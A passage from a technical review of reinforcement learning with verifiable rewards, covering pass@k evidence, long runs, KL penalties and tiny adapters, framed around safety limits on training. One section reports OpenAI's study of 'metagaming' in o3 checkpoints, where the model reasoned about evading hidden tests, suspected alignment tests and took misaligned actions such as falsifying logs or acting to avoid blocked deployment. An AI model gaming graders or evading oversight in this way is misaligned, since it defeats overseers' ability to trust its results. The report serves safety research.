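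2. Choose 10 problems that the model solves only after many tries and 10 that lie just beyond its reach, and fine-tune it on a stronger model's solutions to them.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to stretch the model but with enough successes to learn from.

The second step is meant to give GRPO some correct answers to reinforce on hard problems. After three rounds, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum models solved 226 of the 538 problems in total that the starting models had left unsolved, but failed on 38 that the starting models could solve.

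The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can move this boundary, since a teacher supplied some of the solutions. The teacher supplied only about 20 per round, but the ordinary RLVR models got none, so the comparison can't separate the teacher's effect from the curriculum's.

The baselines also look suspiciously low. One of the starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is a reasoning model, yet it scored 15.2% on MATH-500 and 0% on AIME 2024 with one try. It may have run out of tokens or failed to put its answers in the expected format. If so, training could raise pass@256 by teaching the model to finish. Yang found that this explains a large part of many RLVR gains. Random guessing would solve about 23% of AIME problems within 256 tries, which is more than three of the five models solved on AIME 2025 before training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cai and colleagues count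 86 unsolved problems at the start, but their own pass@256 scores imply 53. The study is promising evidence for curricula, but much less clean than the constructed tasks.

### From constructed tasks to real ones

Composition also helps on ordinary maths problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. It trained models on these pairs and tested them on chains of three. A 4B model scored 69%, compared with 40% after RLVR on the separate problems, and a 30B model scored 78%, compared with 58%. These are average accuracies, so the gains could come from greater reliability on chains that the models could already solve.

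Practice on separate skills carries over less dependably to problems that combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often brought accuracy on individual maths skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed on problems that needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on separate skills doesn't reliably improve composed tasks, although training on composed tasks improves the separate skills. Skills may be easier to combine in coding. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4B model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects, practising one feature at a time, such as gravity or a rotating box. It could then write programs that combined features, perhaps because it could simply merge two pieces of code.

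How easily a model learns a combination of skills depends on its structure as well as its number of steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown and sorted their solutions by structure. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and continued to have trouble with expressions such as a − (b × (c + d)), where most of the operations are on the right. They also solved puzzles whose structures never appeared in training, so they were reusing parts of solutions and not just memorizing whole patterns.

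A model's earlier training also affects whether RLVR broadens what it can do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) ran reinforcement learning on checkpoints from the middle of pre-training and tested them on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 without SFT, but when SFT came first, it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. Some of the narrowing that researchers attribute to RLVR may therefore depend on the preceding SFT.

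Most of these experiments test whether a model can combine known steps, which is only one way to acquire a new ability. Two also test for new strategies. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different approach from the one practised in training. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, the 4B model could almost never simulate qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as special periodic paths. Both results are from 2025 and concern particular training sets, so they are weak evidence about what a model can learn from larger runs on more varied problems.

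## Longer and larger training runs

Most of the experiments described so far used models with at most 32 billion parameters and trained them for a few hundred steps, mainly on maths. Runs of several thousand steps, and one on a trillion-parameter model, had similar results. Training makes models much more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, and lets them solve a smaller number that they couldn't solve before. But a long run can move a model much further from its base than you would guess from its logs, and there is little public evidence about the strongest current models.

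### Thousands of steps on mixed tasks

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained the first ProRL model. Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already write long solutions. The training data included 40,000 maths problems, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 science questions, 24,000 coding problems and 10,000 exercises in following instructions. Over about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, single-try scores rose by about 15 points in maths, 14 in coding and 55 on logic puzzles.

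Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format. The starting model kept putting its answers in a box when the puzzles required a particular tag, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. On several harder categories, including abstract grid puzzles and games, the trained model often made no real progress. The team suspected that the model lacked the necessary skills or background knowledge, and suggested fine-tuning it on examples first. This fits the results on the constructed tasks, where reinforcement learning needed at least a few successes to start from.

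The original ProRL paper made a stronger claim, reporting tasks that the starting model never solved, however many answers the researchers sampled, and that the trained model solved every time. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested puzzles that the paper had singled out as hard for the starting model. On nine of them, the starting model caught up given enough tries. In one graph-colouring task, the starting model was right 12% of the time and the first ProRL model 96%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 tries. The ProRL model kept its lead on three other puzzles at the largest number of tries tested, and the starting model overtook it on a further three.

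Wu and colleagues also counted the questions that each trained model gained or lost relative to its starting model, using between 1,024 and 16,384 tries per question:

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, 1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
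| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but the starting models had solved many more questions than they had missed. ProRL v2 lost 175 of the 2,563 questions its starting model had solved (6.8%) and gained 48 of the 841 it had missed (5.7%). These rates are similar, so the raw counts understate ProRL's ability to solve new problems. Even so, the trained models rarely kept a lead over their starting models after thousands of tries.

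The BoxNet puzzle was one of the three on which ProRL kept its lead, but this may not have required long training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems alone for 200 steps. The share of BoxNet problems it solved within 1,024 tries (pass@1024) rose from 34% to 51%, while its pass@1024 on maths usually fell. The base model was right on BoxNet only 3.8% of the time, so it had a lot of room to improve. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on one coding test.

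Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to sort solutions by strategy. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one coding problem, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search. The base model may still use such strategies occasionally, because 16 samples can easily miss a rare one.

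### More steps or more samples

NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that pass@1 and pass@k kept rising over more than 3,000 training steps. These gains may be compatible with the losses that Wu and colleagues found, which often appear only at a very large k.

The gains had nearly stopped by step 3,000. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued from that checkpoint in two ways, sampling either 16 or 512 answers to each problem:

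| Answers per problem | Extra training time | Maths | Coding | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 | 134 hours | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 | 98 hours | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 | 174 hours | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Larger groups of sampled answers are more likely to contain a rare success. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 includes a correct answer 1.6% of the time and a group of 512 does so 40% of the time. Larger groups also help, according to Liu and colleagues, because they leave out fewer correct answers. When most of the sampled answers are correct, raising their probabilities lowers the probability of everything the model didn't sample, including other correct answers.

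With equal compute, the larger groups had an average advantage of only a third of a percentage point, and on a few benchmarks neither method helped consistently. The experiment still shows that a plateau can come partly from the training recipe, so it isn't necessarily the limit of what a model can learn.

### What resetting the reference model does

ProRL periodically resets the reference model for its KL penalty. This is because the penalty from a fixed reference can come to dominate the training objective and leave the model little room to change, according to *Scaling Up RL*. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team made the current model the new reference and cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients. One reset restored coding performance after a sharp drop. ProRL v2 resets its reference every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the KL jumps or progress stalls.

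Each reset brings the logged KL back to zero, because the model and its reference are then identical. The distance from the original starting model remains. Suppose a behaviour begins with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and its odds rise fivefold between resets:

| End of period | Probability of the behaviour | D(current‖latest reference) | D(current‖starting model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.0004 nats | 0.0004 nats |
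| 4 | 5.9% | 0.05 nats | 0.32 nats |
| 6 | 61% | 0.31 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 8 | 97.5% | 0.05 nats | 8.9 nats |

The logged values never exceed 0.31 nats per response, and the values at the end of all eight periods add up to only 0.8 nats, less than a tenth of the true total. A developer can find the total only by keeping the first checkpoint and calculating the probabilities it gives to the final model's responses. This takes little compute compared with training.

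The earlier weight comparison also suggests that the ProRL models moved further than others trained from the same starting point.

### A trillion-parameter run

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied reinforcement learning on maths directly to a pre-trained base model, without any worked solutions from people or other models. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active for each token, and they trained it on 320 H200 GPUs. The maximum response length grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during training, and they replaced the KL reference every 400 steps.

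After 3,600 steps, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024. A smaller model from the same family, with 104 billion parameters, reached 71.7% after 5,200 steps, so the larger model learned faster and reached a higher score.

Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1024 during the early part of training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a "discovery" phase, in which reinforcement learning brings out ways of reasoning the base model had not shown, followed by a "sharpening" phase, in which the model becomes more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve. On this account, both sides in the dispute over pass@k could be right about different parts of a run.

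The early rise also has more mundane explanations. The reward required answers to follow a strict format and end properly, which a raw base model has to learn. The model may also learn to finish within the length limit, which Yang found can account for a large part of an apparent gain. The plateau is also ambiguous, because pass@1024 can level off when few unsolved problems remain on the test, and guessing can inflate it on short numerical answers. The curves therefore support the two-phase description better than they support the claim that the first phase discovers new reasoning.

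Even so, the result differs from what one might expect from Yue and colleagues' experiments, because pass@1024 didn't fall from the start. It also suggests that a developer who limited training to the discovery phase would give up a lot of reliability.

The trained model's style still shows traces of its pre-training. It sometimes writes that it has had a "brain fart" or will "wing it", or calls its own idea "genius". Tang and colleagues suspect that these phrases come from internet forums in the pre-training data. They also argue that pre-training sets a rigid upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, but their experiment can't establish that, since another training recipe might have raised the plateau.

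### The starting-point problem

The first stage of Ring-Zero began from a true base model, but the second began from a fine-tuned one. Tang and colleagues sampled solutions from the first-stage model, kept the shortest correct ones and removed redundant passages. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these solutions and started a new reinforcement learning run from it, this time without a KL penalty.

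| Stage | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|
| First reinforcement learning run | 84.2% |
| Base model fine-tuned on the first run's solutions | 88.1% |
| Second reinforcement learning run | 92.5% |

Comparing the second run's starting and final models would cover only the last 4.4 points. The distance from the base would also include everything the fine-tuning copied from the first run's solutions, which retain much of what that run learned even though its weights are gone.

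Fine-tuning on these solutions can also transfer the effects of reinforcement learning to a different model. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the 104B base model on solutions from the trillion-parameter model, it scored 86.2% on AIME 2024, compared with about 71% after its own long reinforcement learning run. If someone then trained this fine-tuned model further and reported a small KL from where that training started, the figure would leave out most of the change from the base model.

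ProRL has the same problem. Its starting model was trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues' count of 48 gained questions therefore measures what ProRL added to a reasoning model, not what the whole sequence of training added to the original Qwen base. Most of the change from that base probably came before ProRL began.

Going back to a base model doesn't fully solve this either. Some developers, including Olmo's, now add synthetic reasoning examples to pre-training, so a new base model may already have learned from text that earlier reasoning models wrote. This weakens the argument that a model is safer if it stays close to its base, which assumes that the base mainly imitates human writing. A developer could measure only a small distance at each stage even as successive generations moved far from human text.

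### Compute and scaling curves

Frontier developers reveal little about how they divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They also report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Ten times R1-Zero's reinforcement learning budget would be 37.5% of its pre-training compute.

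Other evidence supports the same conclusion less directly. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who write an industry newsletter, say that major capability gains are coming from more reinforcement learning compute. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, the coding company Cursor made its Composer 1.5 model by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model, and spent more on post-training than on pre-training.

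Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study what such increases achieve. They fitted this curve to accuracy on held-out maths problems:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the accuracy at the start, A is the ceiling that the run approaches, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply accuracy rises. If B is 1, a run makes 80% of that gain by four times C_mid and 90% by nine times C_mid. The paper's largest experiment trained an 8B model for 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted accuracy over the next 50,000.

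The ceiling A depended on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, even though this change gave the model no new knowledge. Other choices, such as how to normalize advantages, mostly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. A plateau therefore shows the limit of a particular recipe on particular data, and a better recipe could take the same base model further.

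These curves track average accuracy, so they don't show whether a run lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, or how far its outputs move from the base model's. They may also be less reliable outside the training domain. Cheng and colleagues found that early results predicted later ones better for some training data and tests than for others.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. If this is right, developers can't keep relying on larger reinforcement learning runs for long. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the estimate is based on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

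### How little information each answer provides

Reinforcement learning is expensive partly because the model must write a whole solution to get one reward. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the move from ever-larger pre-training runs to this kind of training. A right-or-wrong check provides at most one bit of information, and it provides that much only when the model is right half the time. At accuracy p, the average is

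$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

A pass/fail reward provides an average of 0.47 bits per attempt at 10% accuracy, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.0015 bits at 1 in 10,000. SFT instead trains on every token of a supplied solution. At an entropy of 0.3 nats per token, a 10,000-token solution contains about 4,300 bits, although most of them concern wording and have little to do with whether the answer is right.

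A whole training run gets little information from its rewards. Cheng and colleagues' 200 steps involved about 1.6 million responses, so marking each one right or wrong would provide at most 1.6 million bits, or 0.2 megabytes. This supports the view that most of a reasoning model's knowledge comes from pre-training, since rewards alone couldn't supply it.

A small amount of information can change the model's behaviour more than slightly. Selecting a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses takes only about 20 bits. Collecting those bits is slow, because an almost certain failure provides very little information, but a large enough run can still do it.

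### Frontier models

By late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. Tang and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 98.3% on AIME 2026, so tests like it can no longer separate the best models. No frontier developer appears to have published pass@k or KL comparisons between its strongest models and their bases. A new proof, often found with tools and a lot of inference compute, doesn't show whether the model's base could have found the same proof in a practical number of tries.

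*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) provides some public evidence of how a frontier model's reasoning changed during training. OpenAI studied checkpoints from part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, and looked for "metagaming", which it defines as reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the scenario the model has been given. In one coding task, for example, the model considered whether hidden tests would detect that it had got around the requirements.

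Metagaming became more common in tests of both capabilities and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model explicitly suspected an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though this part of training included no alignment tests. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase, because in a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight outside the scenario.

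This shows that a large run can change more than accuracy on the trained tasks. The measured distance could still be small. An increase from 2% to 20.6% of responses can take as little as 0.31 nats per response, and a KL penalty calculated on training problems wouldn't directly measure a change that appears in other scenarios. Since the earlier checkpoint already reasoned this way in 2% of responses, training may have amplified an existing behavior.

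The model's behaviour did not reliably get worse as metagaming increased. In a test where the model could give a safety board false answers about its attitude to power, the rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end of training as at the start. OpenAI also found no sign that the model had adopted a generally malicious persona. But understanding what training rewards is one of Carlsmith's conditions for scheming, so more of this kind of reasoning matters even if the model's actions stay the same.

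Later alignment training reduced metagaming in the log test from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. But both rose in a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether metagaming fell in the log test because the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only because it stopped writing that reasoning down.

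## What limits on training cost in capability

In most published experiments, limits on training have reduced capability only slightly. Training just a few hundred parameters can preserve most of the gain from RLVR on maths, and a light KL penalty usually lowers accuracy by about a point and sometimes prevents a collapse. But these limits restrict training less than they seem to, and almost all the evidence comes from maths problems and models with at most 14 billion parameters.

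### Few trainable parameters

A developer can freeze a model and train only a small adapter. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. At rank 1, the smallest setting, an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters, or 0.04% of the model's size.

*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that rank-1 adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning on school and competition maths with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers chose Llama because Qwen models see a lot of maths in pre-training, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, adapters of several sizes learned at almost the same pace as full training. The company had expected this because the rewards carry little information. In one of its runs, about 320,000 answers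 were marked right or wrong, which gives at most 320,000 bits, and the adapter had nearly ten times that many parameters.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much smaller with a method called TinyLoRA. It replaces each weight matrix W with

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

where U, Σ and V describe the two directions in which W acts most strongly, and each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v. Many layers can share the same ones, so an adapter for a whole model can have as few as one trainable number.

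With 13 of these numbers, which take up 26 bytes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K. It is unclear how much of an improvement this was, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table. Averages over six maths tests, most of them harder, are more informative:

| Trainable parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
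| 13 | 50.1% | – |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

For the instruction-tuned model, training 13 parameters gave two thirds of the gain from full training, and 196 gave 87%. Morris and colleagues sum up their results as about 90% of the gain with 1,000 times fewer parameters. But restricting the number of trained parameters lost more of the gain when training began from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, where 196 parameters gave only 29% and even 100,352 gave 80%. An instruction-tuned model has already learned to follow instructions and format its answers, so a tiny adapter has less to change. The small parameter count for that model doesn't include the changes made by its earlier training.

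The comparison with full training may also overstate how well the small adapters do. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each adapter size and kept the best, but took the scores for full training from the SimpleRL paper.

SFT did much worse with so few parameters. On GSM8K, training 120 parameters gave 95% accuracy with reinforcement learning and 84% with SFT, from the lower starting score of 76%. The researchers estimate that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do equally well. They suggest that SFT has to store every detail of the example solutions, including their wording, whereas a reward picks out the features that matter for correctness. But their SFT examples didn't come from the model being trained, and SFT on a model's own correct answers might need far fewer parameters.

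Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that very large models may need to train only a handful of parameters for many tasks, but they tested only maths and no models near that size.

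Cheap training runs also support the use of small adapters. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with LoRA, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 23.3% to 43.3%. Reproducing the best checkpoint costs about $9, including evaluation. The starting model had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and the researchers suspect that the adapter mainly taught it a more effective format. Luck may account for part of the gain, because the test has only 30 questions, of which the model answered 13 correctly instead of 7, and the checkpoint was chosen for its high scores.

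Other results are less favourable. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, trained the same 1.5B model with more than a dozen methods and averaged its scores over six maths tests:

| What training could change | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 40.5% |
| Every weight | 44.9% |
| A rank-32 LoRA adapter | 42.5% |
| A DoRA adapter, which handles the size and direction of weights separately | 46.6% |
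| Only scaling vectors around frozen random matrices (VeRA) | 40.7% |
| Only the scale of some internal activations (IA³) | 22.3% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning needs a minimum number of trainable parameters. Their results show that very small adapters can fail, but the cause is less clear. A method with too little capacity should leave the model about where it started, so IA³'s fall to 22.3% looks more like unstable training. Yin and colleagues also used one learning rate for every method. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times that for full training, so a shared rate can't suit both. A 1.5B model may also need more trainable parameters than a 7B one, as the trend within the Qwen family suggests.

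Yin and colleagues' results also conflict with TinyLoRA's on which directions are safe to train. In their tests, an adapter that started from each matrix's principal directions collapsed to 0.2%, which they attribute to RLVR's tendency to avoid those directions. But TinyLoRA works well even though it moves weights only along the two strongest directions, so the collapse may have more to do with how that adapter trains than with the directions themselves.

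### Why a small adapter can make a large change

The number of trainable parameters limits how many ways a model can move, but not how far. Suppose an adapter has one trainable parameter, which adds the same amount to the score of "Wait" at every position. Where "Wait" has a probability of 10%, adding 2.2 raises it to 50%, which might make the model more careful. Adding 9.1 raises it to 99.9%, which would make the model write almost nothing but "Wait".

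With the small adapters that Thinking Machines trained, Qwen3-8B-Base also learned to backtrack, check its work and write longer solutions, as it did with full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, so a small adapter does not necessarily make a smaller version of the same change.

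Thirteen 16-bit numbers contain 208 bits, about ten times the number needed to pick out a one-in-a-million behaviour, and can specify about 10^62 different adapters. Most of those adapters may be useless, and none may produce a given unwanted behaviour, but the parameter count alone doesn't rule that behaviour out.

### KL penalties and clipping

A KL penalty discourages divergence but doesn't cap it. SimpleRL and DeepSeek-R1 both used a coefficient of 0.001, so the penalty for 100 nats of divergence over a response offsets about 0.1 of reward, or less once GRPO rescales the reward. The penalty for the 2.3 nats that could raise a model's accuracy from 10% to 100% would offset only about 0.002. The penalty therefore does almost nothing to limit accuracy, and mainly discourages the much larger divergence that comes from changes in style and wording.

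Measured losses in capability are small. *AGPO* (2026) compared penalty coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Compared with no penalty, the strongest one lowered average pass@1 over five maths tests from 43.7% to 42.5%, and average pass@256 from 77.4% to 77.0%. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B from 41.5% to 53.4% with a penalty and to 54.0% without one. With another reward design, the penalty raised the score by 0.8 points.

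The pass@256 result is more favourable than that of Yue and colleagues, who found that a penalty of 0.001 made pass@128 much lower. The algorithm in *AGPO* relies more on making wrong answers less likely, which may preserve variety even without a penalty.

Many developers have dropped the penalty because they see little benefit from it. *iGRPO* (2026) tested coefficients up to 0.001, found only marginal differences and chose zero to simplify training and reduce computation. A penalty requires keeping a reference model and running it on every response. It can also hold back learning in long runs, so ProRL resets its reference model. Pu, Li and colleagues add in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) that recipes such as DAPO can do without a penalty because they have enough fresh problems to avoid training repeatedly on the same ones.

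Comparing DAPO with SimpleRL seems to suggest a much larger loss of capability, but the two recipes also differ in ways other than their limits, including how they select training problems. From the same 32B base model, DAPO gained about 37 points on AIME 2024 with no penalty and looser clipping, while SimpleRL gained about 17 with both limits in place. If the limits explained the whole difference, they would have cut the gain by more than half. The coefficient sweeps suggest that the penalty itself explains little of the gap, although they used smaller models.

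There is less evidence on how much clipping reduces capability. Pu and colleagues made only one update per batch of answers, so the probability ratio was always 1 and clipping never took effect. In one experiment in *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) widened the clipping range and found that this alone didn't raise the model's best score. Neither result is surprising if clipping mostly limits the size of each update and not the total distance the model moves from its base.

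The penalty matters more in some other settings. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trained models to find items on a computer screen, reports that results were very sensitive to the penalty's coefficient and that setting it too low hurt them. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a penalty when rewards were rare and came only at the end. That experiment trained models from scratch and penalized divergence from the model that had written the latest answers. The penalty therefore kept each update small but did not tie the model to a base.

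### Anchors in long runs

Huang and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty can rescue a run that has begun to go wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its AIME 2024 score peaked, at step 140. After that, the reward on training problems and the length of responses kept rising while the AIME score fell. They went back to the best checkpoint and continued from there with that checkpoint as the reference:

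- With coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline.
- With a coefficient of 1.0, it prevented the decline, but the model stopped improving.

Stronger penalties reduced D(trained‖reference) sharply but D(reference‖trained) much less, which suggests that the trained model was losing many of the reference model's ways of solving problems.

Huang and colleagues got better results with two changes. They added one correct answer from the reference model to every group of answers, so that training kept reinforcing solutions the model might otherwise lose. They also removed the penalty and optimized a mixture of the two models' token probabilities. Average accuracy on three maths tests rose from 40.6% at the best checkpoint to 45.8% after another 200 steps. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the same method raised it from 45.6% to 54.3%. Average pass@16, which measures coverage, also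 rose by nearly 2 points in both cases. The researchers chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which somewhat inflates the gains on that test.

This is weak support for keeping a model near its base. The anchor was a checkpoint that had already moved a long way, and periodically replacing it with a newer one gave better results than keeping it fixed. Huang and colleagues mention in a footnote that a penalty towards the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly. But they applied that penalty after the model had spent 140 steps moving away, so it would have pulled the model back towards worse behaviour. Applying a penalty from the first step is a different intervention, and it lowered scores by only about a point in the coefficient sweeps.

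Pu and colleagues provide better evidence for anchoring a model to its starting point. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks in nine simulated apps by writing and running Python over dozens of turns. A program then checks the final state of the apps. There were only 90 training tasks, and the agent attempted each one 32 times in each of 90 training steps. Throughout training, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 penalized divergence from the starting model.

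Runs with and without the penalty learned at nearly the same rate until about step 70. Then the unpenalized model's entropy collapsed and its score on the development tasks stalled at 81.6%, while the penalized model's score rose to 87.3%. On separate test tasks, the unpenalized model scored 7.0 points lower. Each variant had only one run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The entropy curves suggest that the unpenalized model stalled because, as the agent mastered its few training tasks, every attempt in most groups succeeded and provided no training signal, and the model had by then lost the variety it needed to learn from the remaining groups.

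The trained agent completed 86.9% of the test tasks in a single run, while the starting model completed 58.9% at least once in four tries. On a harder set that includes unfamiliar apps, the figures were 67.6% and 37.7%. Pu and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability that resampling can't reach. But four tries is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands used in the pass@k dispute, and the starting model, Qwen3-14B, had already been through post-training. Still, the comparison shows that a lightly penalized agent can improve a great deal on long tasks.

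Under a light penalty, the agent can also move far from its starting model. If it wrote 10,000 tokens in an episode and diverged by 0.1 nats at each, the total would be 1,000 nats, and a coefficient of 0.0001 would reduce the reward by only 0.1. The same paper used a coefficient 100 times larger to train Qwen3.5-9B to fix bugs in real software. The model's success rate rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, so a large gain was still possible under a stronger penalty, though there was no unpenalized run for comparison.

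### Too little and too much movement

A model learns nothing if training hardly moves it from its base, as happened in the four low-learning-rate runs by Marchenko and colleagues that stayed near a KL of 0.0002. Their successful run gained 12 points on GSM8K with no loss on two tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The four runs can't show that a limit of 0.0002 is too tight, because the low learning rate kept the models from finding the best policy at any given distance from the base model. If the figure is per token, a 200-token solution could diverge by 0.04 nats, which is more than the theoretical minimum of 0.03 for the successful run's 12-point gain. A limit of 0.0002 nats per token might therefore reduce capability much less than these runs suggest, if the model moved in the most useful direction.

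Moving a model too far from its base can be worse than not moving it at all. In the decline that Huang and colleagues studied, the model seems to have learned habits that suited the training problems and failed on new ones. This wasn't ordinary reward hacking, since the same kind of check scored both the training and the test answers. *AGPO* also reports a noticeable decline in long runs without a penalty. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell.

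A KL penalty doesn't always prevent such damage. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a vision model to move through a scene until it reached a given viewpoint. The model succeeded 24.8% of the time before GRPO. Afterward, it succeeded 9.4% of the time with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and 15.0% with a stronger penalty of 0.05.

The main measurements are as follows. A negative cost means that the limit improved the model.

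| Limit | Measured cost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 13 trainable parameters | a third of the gain | 7B instruction-tuned model, six maths tests |
| 392 trainable parameters | 5% of the gain | same model and tests |
| 392 trainable parameters | 30% of the gain | 7B maths base model, same tests |
| Rank-1 adapter, 3 million parameters | none detected | Llama-3.1-8B, maths, tuned learning rates |
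| Scaling vectors only (VeRA) | nearly all of the gain | 1.5B distilled model, maths, one learning rate |
| KL coefficient of 0.001 | 1.3 points of pass@1 | 7B maths base model, five tests |
| KL coefficient of 1.0 | all further improvement | 7B maths model, continued from its best checkpoint |
| KL coefficient of 0.0001 | −7.0 points | 14B agent, 90 tasks repeated many times, one run each |

### From maths benchmarks to safety policy

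A safety limit must not take away too much capability from the models that people worry about, which carry out long tasks with tools. School and competition maths is a favourable case for tight limits because models see a great deal of it in pre-training, solutions are short, and the starting model often knows every step. Llama's greater need for parameters suggests that tight limits reduce capability more when pre-training has covered a subject less well. An agent may also have to learn more separate facts about unfamiliar software than 26 bytes can store.

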